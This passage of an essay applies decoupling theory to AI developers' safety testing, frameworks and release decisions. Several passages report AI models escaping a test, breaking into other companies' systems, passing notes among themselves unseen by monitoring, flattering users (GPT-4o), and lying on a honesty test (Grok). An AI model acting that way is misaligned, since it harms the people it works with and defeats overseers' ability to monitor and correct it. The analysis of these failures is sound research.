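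Many prediction markets probably ended for more ordinary reasons. Google's first one wound down because its founders left and nobody knew what to do with it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. Some employees started another in 2020 that produced plenty of forecasts, but *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (Schwartz, 2024) describes how hard it was to turn them into something decision-makers could act on.

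### Three kinds of misuse

These cases include three different problems. People may ignore a tool because it is poor, ignore a good one, or change a tool's output to allow what they already wanted to do.

| Problem | Clearest example | What identifies it | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a poor tool | Irrelevant drug alerts | A review finds that most of the ignored results did not matter | Improve the tool or remove it |
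| Ignoring a good tool | Markets that managers closed after bad news | The tool beats the other available estimates, but decisions stay the same | Require someone with authority to respond to the results |
| Altering the output | Value at risk at JPMorgan | The method changes just when its result would force an unwelcome decision | Give control of the method to people who do not gain from the result |

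The evidence is strongest for poor tools, because reviewers can check drug alerts one by one. It is less direct for good tools. Cowgill and Zitzewitz measured the accuracy of prediction markets at three companies, but nobody has published the accuracy of the markets that managers closed. At JPMorgan, investigators had internal documents that outsiders rarely see, so other organizations may alter results without anyone finding out.

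The Virginia and Ontario cases don't fit this pattern neatly. Virginia's risk scores were somewhat informative, and judges used them except when doing so conflicted with another aim. Better predictions would not have resolved that conflict. Researchers disagree about whether the Ontario teams used the checklist at all.

When most of a tool's results are poor, people learn to ignore the good ones too, as doctors do with important alerts after seeing many irrelevant ones. A tool's real faults can also give people a reason to change an inconvenient result. JPMorgan's staff could argue that the old model exaggerated risk, and the pharmaceutical company's managers redrew forecasts because their system could project only straight lines.

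### An alert that doctors kept heeding

Some people have a genetic variant that makes them break down ibuprofen and similar painkillers slowly, which increases the risk of side effects. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined alerts that warned prescribers when a patient was known to have such a variant. Prescribers accepted 63% of the 2,361 alerts between 2020 and 2024. The yearly rate stayed between 60% and 66% and showed no sign of the decline that occurred in Kentucky and Virginia.

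These alerts differed from most drug warnings. Each one depended on the patient's genes, so it usually gave the prescriber new information. There were fewer than 500 a year on average, too few to overwhelm anyone. They also concerned a choice the prescriber was making at that moment, and other painkillers were often available.

Even the overrides followed a sensible pattern. Of the 882 alerts that prescribers overrode, 845 concerned patients who had taken such a painkiller before. A doctor might reasonably expect these patients to tolerate it again, although earlier use does not prove it is safe. When the patient had no record of taking one, prescribers accepted 96% of the alerts. The acceptance figures don't measure whether patients had fewer side effects, but they show that prescribers responded to the warnings for five years, mostly when the information was probably new to them.

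## Why do organizations keep tools that do not guide their decisions?

A tool that never changes a decision has no value under the formula from decision theory, but an organization can still gain from having it. Customers may trust the organization more, investors may give it money, and managers may escape blame when something goes wrong. Researchers have studied these gains since the 1970s, mostly in schools, government agencies and large companies. Their main theory is about decoupling, which means keeping an organization's formal rules and procedures separate from the work its people actually do.

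### Looking rational to outsiders

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that many organizations copy procedures that their society regards as rational, whether or not the procedures help with the work. They called the beliefs behind these procedures myths, although a myth in this sense can be true. People take it for granted that a well-run company has a personnel department or a safety programme, and they rarely ask for evidence that it works. The argument has six steps:

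1. Laws, professions and public opinion establish that a responsible organization has certain departments, experts and procedures.
2. Organizations adopt them in order to look competent, which attracts money and support. An organization without them looks negligent, and may pay for this through higher insurance premiums or legal liability.
3. The procedures often fit daily work badly, because they are general and each case is particular. They can also conflict with one another, since they come from different professions and authorities.
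4. Enforcing every procedure would therefore disrupt the work and create a public record of failures, while dropping the procedures would cost the organization its support.
5. The organization keeps the procedures but lets people work as they see fit. Managers leave the work to professionals, set vague goals and avoid collecting data on results.
6. Everyone assumes that everyone else is competent and acting in good faith. Managers avoid inspections that might disturb this assumption, and outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees often accept the formal procedures at face value.

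Meyer and Rowan give an example that resembles an unused forecasting system. A company may employ economists whose analyses justify its plans to investors, "though no one may read, understand, or believe them". If a plan fails, managers can cite the analyses to show that they decided carefully. The analyses help the company with investors and after a failure, even if they never affected a decision.

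An organization could instead admit that its procedures do not suit the work, or promise to reform them. Meyer and Rowan thought both would damage its standing, because admitting this would discredit the procedures and promising reform would mean conceding that the current ones are wrong. Separating the procedures from the work is more stable. It doesn't require anyone to lie, and staff who believe in the organization may work hard behind the scenes to keep things running.

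The theory applies to some organizations more than others. Customers can inspect a car, so a manufacturer that makes bad ones will lose sales even if its planning department looks modern. It is much harder to tell how well a school has taught its pupils, so schools depend more on certified teachers and approved courses. Meyer and Rowan supported their argument with examples, not measurements, and ended with hypotheses for other researchers to test.

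### Information as a sign of competence

In *Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol*, Feldman and March (1981) asked why organizations collect so much information they do not use. They described organizations that request reports and ignore them, or decide first and look for supporting information afterwards. Some complain that they have too little information to decide while neglecting what they already have.

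Several of the reasons they gave have nothing to do with appearances. When a manager requests a report, another department often does the work of producing it. Organizations also collect information without a particular decision in mind, to notice surprises. And the people who supply information often want a particular decision, so those who receive it have good reason to discount what they are told.

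Organizations also keep such tools because of how decisions look to observers. Managers expect more blame for a bad decision if they skipped an available analysis than if they ordered an unnecessary one. People in modern societies expect good decisions to rest on information. Observers usually cannot judge whether a manager decides well, because results arrive late and depend partly on luck. But they can see whether the manager asks for data, so managers have an incentive to ask for more than they need.

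Data collected for show are useful only if somebody knows about them, whereas an organization watching for surprises would also collect data in private and react when a surprise came. Feldman and March's essay is theoretical and does not measure how much each reason contributes. An organization that ignores most of its data may therefore be showing off or waiting for the rare result that matters.

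### Plans that companies announced and did not carry out

Researchers could measure decoupling at large American companies of the 1980s because the companies' formal plans and later actions both left public records. Investors were demanding that chief executives pay more attention to shareholders. Many companies responded with long-term incentive plans, which pay executives in shares or cash if the company meets performance goals over three to six years. Chief executives had reason to dislike these plans, which made their pay less certain.

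Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, studied 408 companies and found 197 new plans between 1985 and 1991. Under 102 of these plans (52%), the company never granted the chief executive anything. Slow implementation does not explain this, since every company that used its plan made the first grants when it adopted it.

The researchers also measured the stock market's reaction by calculating the excess return, which is how much a company's share price rose beyond what would be expected from shares of similar risk. The table gives this for the day the company mailed its announcement to shareholders and the day before. In about half of the announcements, the company explained that the plan would align the executive's interests with those of shareholders. The last column concerns another reform that investors wanted, to stop chief executives from also chairing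 the board that supervises them.

| Type of plan | Number | Excess return | Excess return with the explanation | Excess return without it | Odds of later separating the two jobs, compared with companies without a new plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used | 95 | 1.85% | 2.15% | 1.44% | 66% lower |
| Never used | 102 | 2.13% | 2.83% | 1.37% | 56% lower |

Investors rewarded unused plans about as much as used ones, and the gains had not disappeared a year later. Companies normally announced a plan and its first grants in the same document, so an attentive reader could have noticed when the grants were missing. Westphal and Zajac suggest that investors try to guess how other investors will react, and earlier announcements of this kind had usually raised share prices.

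The unused plans may also have done harm. Companies that adopted one were less likely to separate the jobs of chief executive and chair afterwards, perhaps because the plan had eased shareholder pressure. Alternatively, chief executives powerful enough to leave a plan unused may also have been powerful enough to remain chair. The study adjusted for how much control the board had beforehand, which makes this second explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

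Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, then looked for conditions that predict such gaps. They studied share repurchase programmes, in which a board authorizes its company to buy back some of its own shares. Investors tend to welcome these programmes, partly because they return cash that managers might otherwise waste. But the authorization does not oblige the company to buy any shares.

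The 412 companies in this sample adopted 544 programmes between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years. While a programme was open, a company bought on average only 9% of the available shares per year. Companies had bought an average of about 43% of the shares authorized under the programmes they had adopted in the preceding ten years.

Companies bought back less when the chief executive had more power over the board. The measure of power combined four facts:

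- how long the executive had served compared with the directors
- how many directors had joined since the executive took office
- whether the executive also chaired the board
- how many shares the directors owned

Companies also bought back less stock if they had left an incentive plan unused, or if they shared directors with companies that had left repurchase or incentive plans unused. These links were stronger when the chief executive was powerful. The pattern suggests that managers learn from experience that they can leave a plan unused, and do so when the plan would limit their freedom.

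However, power can explain only a little of the difference between companies. After the researchers allowed for other factors, an increase of one standard deviation in the chief executive's power was associated with buying about 0.4 percentage points less of the available shares per year.

A company can also have good reasons not to finish a programme, such as a lawsuit or a price war that uses up its cash. Westphal and Zajac argue that such events should be no more common under powerful chief executives, so the events cannot explain the overall pattern. They could still explain many individual cases. The University of Illinois' *Study: Some stock repurchase plans just empty promises* reports that David Ikenberry, a finance professor who worked on a later study, concluded that only a handful of companies seemed to be misleading the market and that most programmes were "solid and well intentioned".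 The share of programmes that companies left unfinished is a poor estimate of the share they announced for show.

### Following a rule that misses its purpose

The unused incentive plans are an example of policy–practice decoupling. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Bromley and Powell argue that researchers have focused on this kind and overlooked a more common and more consequential one, means–ends decoupling. An incentive plan would show means–ends decoupling if the board made every grant the plan called for but the executive ran the company no better.

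Bromley and Powell expect policy–practice decoupling when an organization adopts a rule mainly to satisfy outsiders, when enforcement is weak, or when staff are unable or unwilling to follow the rule. They expect means–ends decoupling when outsiders insist on the rule but cannot easily observe whether it works. As governments and the public demand more accountability, organizations find it harder to ignore their own rules and become more likely to carry out rules of doubtful value.

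Share repurchases offer some evidence that inspection can close the gap between policy and practice. From January 2004, American companies had to disclose how many shares they had bought back in their quarterly and annual reports. *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases* (2007) tracked 365 programmes announced that year and found that companies had become more likely to complete them. Because the paper compares different periods, better business conditions may have contributed to the increase. Completing a programme also doesn't prove that shareholders benefited, since a company can pay too much for its own shares.

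Inspection can make means–ends decoupling worse because inspectors can tell whether people followed a procedure more easily than whether it achieved anything. Suppose a factory's safety team has 100 hours a month. A safety check takes one hour, and repairing a hazard takes ten. The rules require 60 checks a month, but the team does 20 and spends the other 80 hours repairing eight hazards. If an outside inspector insists on all 60 checks, the team has time to repair only four hazards. The factory is then less safe, unless the extra checks reveal hazards so serious that repairing four of them prevents more harm than repairing the previous eight.

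Bromley and Powell argue that when organizations monitor activities whose effects are hard to see, they become more complex internally, constantly reform themselves, and often divert resources from their main goals. In the factory, the managers might hire a compliance officer to record the inspections and then revise the inspection form when accidents continue. Michael Power's work on auditing describes similar problems. Bromley and Powell reviewed earlier research and did not count cases, so their claim that means–ends decoupling is now more common is a judgment about the literature.

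### How a formal rule comes to govern practice

Recoupling occurs when a rule that was only formal begins to govern practice. It can start with new disclosure requirements or within an organization, even as a result of the organization's efforts to appear to follow the rule.

*From Ritual to Reality* (Tilcsik, 2010) describes a government agency in a post-communist country that adopted a formal budgeting system under outside pressure, while its managers went on dividing the money by their own judgment. To operate the system convincingly, the agency had to recruit people with the right training. Many of these recruits believed in the system, and as they gained numbers and influence, they brought the agency's actual budgeting into line with it.

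This outcome is a problem for any organization that wants to keep a procedure indefinitely just for show. Outsiders are more likely to believe in the procedure if qualified people run it, but qualified people are also more likely to care whether anyone uses the results. They probably need authority as well as conviction to get the results used, since recruits who stayed at the bottom of the agency could have gone on preparing budgets that their superiors ignored.

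Recoupling can also be painful. *The Myth Incarnate* (Hallett, 2010) describes an urban elementary school where teachers had long run their classrooms as they liked, despite the school's formal commitment to holding them accountable. When a new principal began to enforce accountability, the teachers no longer knew what to expect or how to make sense of their work. Hallett called this epistemic distress. The teachers turned against the principal.

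The conflict at the school fits Meyer and Rowan's claim that decoupling keeps disputes down. The principal may still have been right to enforce the policy, since teachers may resist a useful reform as strongly as a useless one. Tilcsik and Hallett each studied a single organization in depth, so their work shows that recoupling can happen, but not how often.

People can also spread decoupling. In Westphal and Zajac's data on stock repurchases, directors who had seen one company leave its plan unused seem to have brought the practice to another. Whether new staff make an organization more or less likely to follow a rule may depend on what they learned elsewhere and whose interests the rule threatens.

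### Muddle, incapacity and useful gaps

A gap between policy and practice can arise without anyone intending it. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational companies under pressure to behave more responsibly. Intentional gaps arose where managers knew much more about the company's conduct than outsiders did, and they depended on how the managers saw their own interests. Other gaps emerged without a plan, where outsiders made competing demands and managers disagreed about how to interpret them.

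An outsider who sees only the unused policy may not be able to tell whether managers are pretending to follow it or the company is too confused or ill-equipped to carry it out, but the right remedy depends on which it is. Disclosure makes it harder for managers to pretend, but it helps much less when divisions disagree about what the policy requires or staff lack the time and training to carry it out. In such a company, pressure to show results quickly may even encourage managers to start pretending.

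Some separation between rules and work is also useful. Meyer and Rowan pointed out that a standard treatment may make little sense for a particular patient, and that an official curriculum may not suit the pupils in a class. A doctor or teacher who then departs from the rule may serve its purpose better than one who obeys it. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether organizations that separate rules from work are less effective overall. They thought people's commitment to the larger purpose might do more good in the long run than efficiency in each daily task.

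This defence holds only if people's judgment is better than the rule, which an organization can sometimes check. At the pharmaceutical company with the forecasting system, downward changes to the forecasts improved accuracy on average and upward changes reduced it. A general appeal to professional judgment would have justified both. If an organization avoids collecting data on results, as Meyer and Rowan expect, it cannot tell which departures from the rule help and which do harm.

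### What would count against the theory?

A common objection to decoupling theory is that it can explain any outcome after the fact. If an organization ignores a rule, supporters of the theory can call the rule ceremonial, and if the organization follows it, they can say the rule was never decoupled or has since been recoupled. Westphal and Zajac made the related complaint in 2001 that earlier case studies had not predicted when decoupling was more or less likely.

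One of Westphal and Zajac's own results illustrates the difficulty. Companies in which large institutional investors, such as pension funds, owned more shares bought back less stock under their programmes, although this link was statistically significant in only two of the four models. Such investors might be expected to have the opposite effect, by watching companies closely and making them keep their promises. Westphal and Zajac suggested that large investors are easier to satisfy with symbols because they find it hard to sell their holdings and value formal signs of good management. This is plausible, but the opposite result would have needed no special explanation.

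The theory is easier to test when researchers state in advance where they expect gaps and who should reward them. Several observations would then count against it:

- **Outsiders reward only the tools that organizations use.** Investors could have raised share prices only for incentive plans that came with grants, but they rewarded unused plans too. The theory passed this test.
- **Gaps stay the same when outsiders can see them.** If companies had completed no more repurchases after 2004, it would have been harder to argue that they had left programmes unfinished because nobody was checking. Completion increased, but other changes might explain this.
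- **Gaps are just as common where results are easy to judge.** Meyer and Rowan expect car manufacturers to connect their procedures to their work more closely than schools do. A comparison of many organizations that found no such difference would undermine a central part of their argument.
- **Organizations keep unused tools just as long when nobody is impressed by them.** In that case habit, low cost or ignorance would be a better explanation than the wish for legitimacy.

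The pharmaceutical company comes close to the last of these. Few outsiders can have known or cared which forecasting system it used, yet it kept the system for about 18 years. Its senior managers found the "System forecasts" reassuring, and Meyer and Rowan count people inside an organization among those it has to satisfy. But if any audience counts, however small, the theory rules out very little. The lack of feedback is a simpler explanation, and it leads to a different prediction. Managers who did not know a tool was useless should change how they use it once they see the figures, while managers who kept it for show should not.

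## What does this predict for AI developers?

The earlier cases and theories suggest five conditions under which a tool is likely to become a ritual:

1. Outsiders reward the organization for having the tool, as investors rewarded incentive plans that companies never used.
2. People cannot easily observe whether the tool succeeds. Meyer and Rowan expected schools to separate rules from work more than car manufacturers do for this reason.
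3. The tool's results conflict with the main business, as JPMorgan's risk limits conflicted with its traders' plans.
4. Users can override the tool without leaving a record. The pharmaceutical company's managers could redraw a baseline forecast without giving a written reason.
5. Nobody measures what the tool adds. The same managers never compared their baselines with the automatic forecasts.

These conditions come from a few cases, and not every case meets all of them. For example, few outsiders cared which forecasting system the pharmaceutical company used. No one has estimated how much each condition matters.

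### Do AI developers meet the conditions?

Outsiders often judge developers by their documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the chip company Nvidia 75% for strong risk culture because its framework mentions embedding risk-aware practices in daily work. Graders who have only published documents can do little else, but a company could earn this score without changing what its engineers do. According to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), it is often unclear whether developers follow their frameworks. Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, have committed to commissioning outside reviews of whether they follow theirs.

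A safeguard's success is hard to observe. If nobody uses a model to make a biological weapon, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have tried.

Developers most clearly meet the condition of conflict with the main business, because a delay costs revenue and gives competitors time to catch up. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites Schuett's argument that the high cost of pausing development gives companies strong incentives to comply only superficially. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in July 2026 that "release cycles have come down greatly", according to a memo quoted in aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*.

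David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, resigned that autumn. He wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

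TechBriefly (2025) summarizes a Financial Times report in which eight people, all OpenAI employees or outside testers, said they had only days to evaluate new models. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and discovered some of its concerning capabilities only after two months. The table shows how long outside testers worked on some later models, based on miclchen's list in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

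| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

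The European Union's code of practice for AI developers considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most serious risks, and only GPT-5 came close. However, the times do not fall steadily, and many developers have not disclosed theirs. The list was also compiled with an AI model's help and only spot-checked.

Three days of testing may still be enough to find an obvious danger. But Apollo Research, an evaluation organization, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed to run would have taken too long. A developer is unlikely to change a decision because of an inconclusive test.

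Safety teams have also lost resources and leaders. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control far more capable AI. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reports that the team got around 1–2%. In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under a vice president responsible for both research and safety, and its head of safety systems left (The Next Web, *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*). The company has also broken up the team that assessed catastrophic risks (The Next Web, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). Merging safety with research might help if it brings safety staff closer to the people who train the models, but it also makes one executive responsible for two goals that can conflict.

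Developers only partly meet the condition about unrecorded overrides. Their frameworks call for written assessments, so a formal decision to go ahead should leave a record. Outsiders can more easily miss a decision to switch a safeguard off. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other companies' systems during tests that the developers ran without some of their usual safeguards. Both developers disclosed the missing safeguards only after the break-ins.

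Measuring what a test adds to a release decision would be fairly simple. Before seeing the results, a developer could write down when it plans to release the model, to whom and with which safeguards, then later compare this plan with what it did. Some developers may do this privately. Outsiders usually see the test results and the release but not the earlier plan, so they cannot make the comparison.

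### Six predictions

If AI developers resemble the organizations in the earlier cases, six things should be true of them. Much of what developers have done was already public by December 2026, so a match is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be. A tool that rarely stops anything may still be a good one, so the useful evidence is what developers do after a bad result or a serious alert.

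1. Evaluation results seldom change releases. Developers mostly release a model on the planned date, to the planned users and with the planned safeguards, even after a worrying result. The prediction fails if worrying results often change any of these.
2. Thresholds loosen as models approach them. JPMorgan introduced a more permissive risk model just when the old one restricted its trading. A developer can have honest reasons to move a threshold, so the timing matters. If developers keep or tighten thresholds when a model comes close, or loosen them just as often when no model is near, the prediction is wrong.
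3. Staff investigate alerts but rarely stop the work, as happened with the breaches at JPMorgan. The opposite would be developers that usually pause an activity when they cannot quickly explain a serious alert, even if the pause is expensive.
4. Staff carry out the tests faithfully, but the results say little about the risk, which would be means–ends decoupling. Results that reliably predict how models behave in real use would refute this. So would evidence that developers often skip or fake the tests, which would be policy–practice decoupling instead.
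5. Laws and audits reward documents over effects, because an inspector can check a document more easily than a safeguard. This is wrong if authorities regularly penalize developers whose documents are in order but whose safeguards failed, or if auditors test the safeguards themselves and developers then improve them.
6. Correction comes from outside, after a visible failure. The pharmaceutical company gave up its routine only when its parent company imposed another system. A visible failure gives outsiders a reason to intervene that they otherwise lack. Developers would refute the prediction by regularly finding and repairing weak tools before anything goes wrong in public.

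### Differences from the earlier cases

AI developers build many of their own safety tools, whereas the pharmaceutical company bought its forecasting system. They employ people who understand how the tests work and can rewrite poor ones, so they are less likely to keep a poor tool out of ignorance. But JPMorgan also built its own risk model, which allowed it to switch to a more convenient method.

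Failures can become public quickly, whereas the downside of the forecasting routine never appeared in any report. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed an attack by an autonomous AI agent. Gioino reports that the attackers were OpenAI models that had escaped from a test. The public learned of the problem within days of Hugging Face's disclosure. But the agents had been passing notes to one another for months beforehand, and OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag what they were doing.

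Seeing failures may not be enough, either. Like the pharmaceutical company with its forecast errors, a developer can know about every incident without knowing whether its tests prevent any. Some failures, such as help with a biological weapon, might also become visible only after it is too late to correct them.

Outside researchers watch AI developers far more closely than anyone watched the forecasters. They test models, compare safety frameworks and publish what they find. But developers are mostly not required to give them access before a release. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that evaluators therefore "have to stay on their good side", and he linked the short testing times and limited access to this dependence (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Outsiders also see little of what happens inside the companies. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI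 told reporters that published evaluations may not represent how developers use their models, according to Gioino.

### Are committed staff enough?

Many people at AI developers care deeply about what the safety tools are for. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading developers signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automated development of AI (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that at AI developers "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". The forecasters had no comparable reason to worry about their system.

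Research on ethics and responsible-AI staff offers a way to test whether such concern is enough. These employees check AI products for problems such as unfairness or threats to privacy. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. They generally found their colleagues agreeable and willing to help. Three things still got in their way:

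- Product managers controlled time and money, and resisted changes that would delay a launch.
- Companies rewarded teams for measurable results such as revenue or user numbers, while the benefits of ethics work were hard to quantify.
- Frequent reorganizations broke up the working relationships that ethics staff depended on. One intern had three bosses in three months.

Ethics staff could rarely require a change, so they had to persuade people. Some avoided the words "ethics" and "fairness" and offered to help make a better product. They had more success when teams consulted them early in the design, but teams often came to them shortly before launch. People who raised concerns also felt they were risking their careers. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined to talk, so the people they interviewed may not be typical.

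*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published by August 2025 and found progress, but also the same basic difficulty as earlier research. Companies had created specialist jobs and adopted more tools, and some had made internal checks mandatory. Yet more than 120 of the studies mentioned that companies often gave responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Staff said they had too few people and too little time for more than superficial tests, and many feared their work was becoming a box-ticking exercise.

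The review relies mostly on interviews and surveys, and specialists in any field may feel that their employer neglects it. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds some direct observation, from about 22 hours of meetings and conversations at one technology organization. A committed governance team had written templates and training materials, but data scientists largely ignored the templates. One team filled them in afterwards, just so it could show clients that it had complied.

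The data scientists' indifference may not have been permanent. In a later experiment with 29 practitioners, Nahar and colleagues found that people who read vivid stories about harms relevant to their own systems spent about ten times as long looking for possible harms. The experiment measured effort and the harms people identified, but not whether anyone changed a product.

Indifference is probably a smaller problem at the leading AI developers than elsewhere, because so many of their employees fear a catastrophe, but lack of authority may be just as big a problem there. Robinson wrote that his former colleagues "try to make good choices", but he thought the company was not taking enough care (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, said that its staff understood the risks well but were "locked in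 a race to get there first", according to Nolan. People who resign in protest are unlikely to represent everyone, but some employees who stayed told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Anthropic responded that it may slow down or hold back even when this is costly, and that it had delayed training a recent model so that it could improve security.

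The recruits in Tilcsik's study made a ceremonial budgeting system real only as they gained numbers and influence. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) similarly argues that whether safety practices change a system's behaviour depends on the authority, incentives and decision-making structures around them. If safety staff keep leaving, they may never gain that influence. In 2026 OpenAI lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics, its former head of mission alignment and a former leader of its safety teams (Axios, *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026).

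## Do evaluation results change what AI developers do?

The first prediction was that developers mostly release models as planned, even after a worrying test result. One way to check this is to collect many worrying results and look for what the companies did about each, as Stephen Casper and three co-authors did in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Harvard's Belfer Center, November 2026).

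The researchers gathered 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about leading models. The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Using criteria set in advance, they judged 179 of the 211 to be significant risks.

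For each significant risk, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had publicly documented it and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Only 25 of the 179 findings (14%) had such a response. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%) and took binding action in only one case.

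The 86% includes any problem that a company fixed without crediting the outside tester, so it is not the share of findings that companies ignored. If developers had fixed half of those 154 problems without giving credit, they would have acted on 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%. The 25 documented responses could also overstate the testers' influence, because a company may credit an outside finding for a change it was going to make anyway.

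The study also leaves out most testing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that developers had run 68% of them internally. Developers may take internal results more seriously because they come from colleagues and arrive before the release decision. An outside report on a model already on sale can lead to a new safeguard, but it comes too late to change the launch date.

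### What the companies' reports explain

In the spring of 2025, AI companies' own reports often didn't explain how test results led to decisions. OpenAI, for example, published results from four biology tests of its model o3. The model did well on one and matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were on the verge of being able to help novices create known biological threats, but could not yet do so. It did not explain how it reached this conclusion from the scores, or which scores would have led to a different one.

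Google reported six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic reported many tests of Claude Sonnet 4 and said the model was below its threshold for biological weapons, but did not make clear which tests led to that conclusion. Google's hacking results were easier to interpret because they were low enough to support its claim that the model lacked dangerous skills.

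A high score does not prove that a model is dangerous, because answering questions about a virus is easier than growing one. A company may have good reasons to think its model cannot help with the hard parts. But readers who do not know which result would have stopped a release cannot tell whether any would have, so they cannot judge the test's value of information.

Later in 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all said that their strongest models might have dangerous biological capabilities. They now based their case for safety on safeguards, mainly filters that block harmful answers and security measures against theft of the model. OpenAI and Anthropic published fairly detailed evidence that their filters worked. Google published almost nothing about its filters. xAI's model still answered direct questions about making the nerve agent sarin, though xAI may have meant its filters to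 be narrow.

This change counts partly against the prediction, since rising scores seem to have led companies to add protection. It also means that once every strong model has the safeguards, another high biology score changes nothing unless it reaches the next threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview says the company may analyse less closely whether a model has crossed a threshold if the model already has the necessary safeguards.

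Individual release decisions are better evidence, because they can show what a company did after a particular result. The company can release the model unchanged, add safeguards, limit who may use it, delay or cancel the release, or combine several of these.

### Releases that went ahead unchanged

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model many people used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts or encouraging their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the launch.

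The automated test results were generally good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model at length, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it in its release process. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' concerns. It did not say in its account who made the decision.

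The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The trial with users was poorly suited to catching this fault, because people often like flattery. OpenAI believes one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If so, both the trial and that training signal favored responses users liked. The company's tests for hallucination and deception could not have prevented the launch either, because OpenAI used them mostly to track progress, not to block releases.

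OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call", added sycophancy tests to its release process, and promised to block launches over bad behaviour even when the evidence was only qualitative. The original decision was more defensible than it looks in hindsight, because the update was easy to reverse and a company that held back every update some testers found odd would release very few.

xAI released a model that had failed a test with a published limit. Its safety framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. According to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article in the newsletter Model Republic, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week after publishing this rule, with a score of 71.9%. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. The article objects that the risk of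 losing control may be greater for coding agents, which take actions on their own. Either way, the result did not change the release.

### Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards it had not used before. The company's policy required these safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

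Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did better than earlier models on tasks about acquiring viruses, and that its sessions with expert testers were more concerning. Several outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. One internal team wrote up the results and another criticized the report. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive then decided to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. They had not established that it crossed the threshold for those safeguards, but they could not rule it out. Anthropic released the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under the old safeguards.

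The new safeguards included filters that monitor conversations and block help with biological weapons. When Anthropic repeated its biology questions with the safeguards on, the safeguards blocked every harmful answer. The company also added more than 100 security controls to make the model harder to steal, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after launching Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February, the company decided to apply the stricter safeguards to its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. Opus 4 would therefore probably have launched with the same safeguards even with lower scores, so this is not a clear case of a test result leading to stronger protection.

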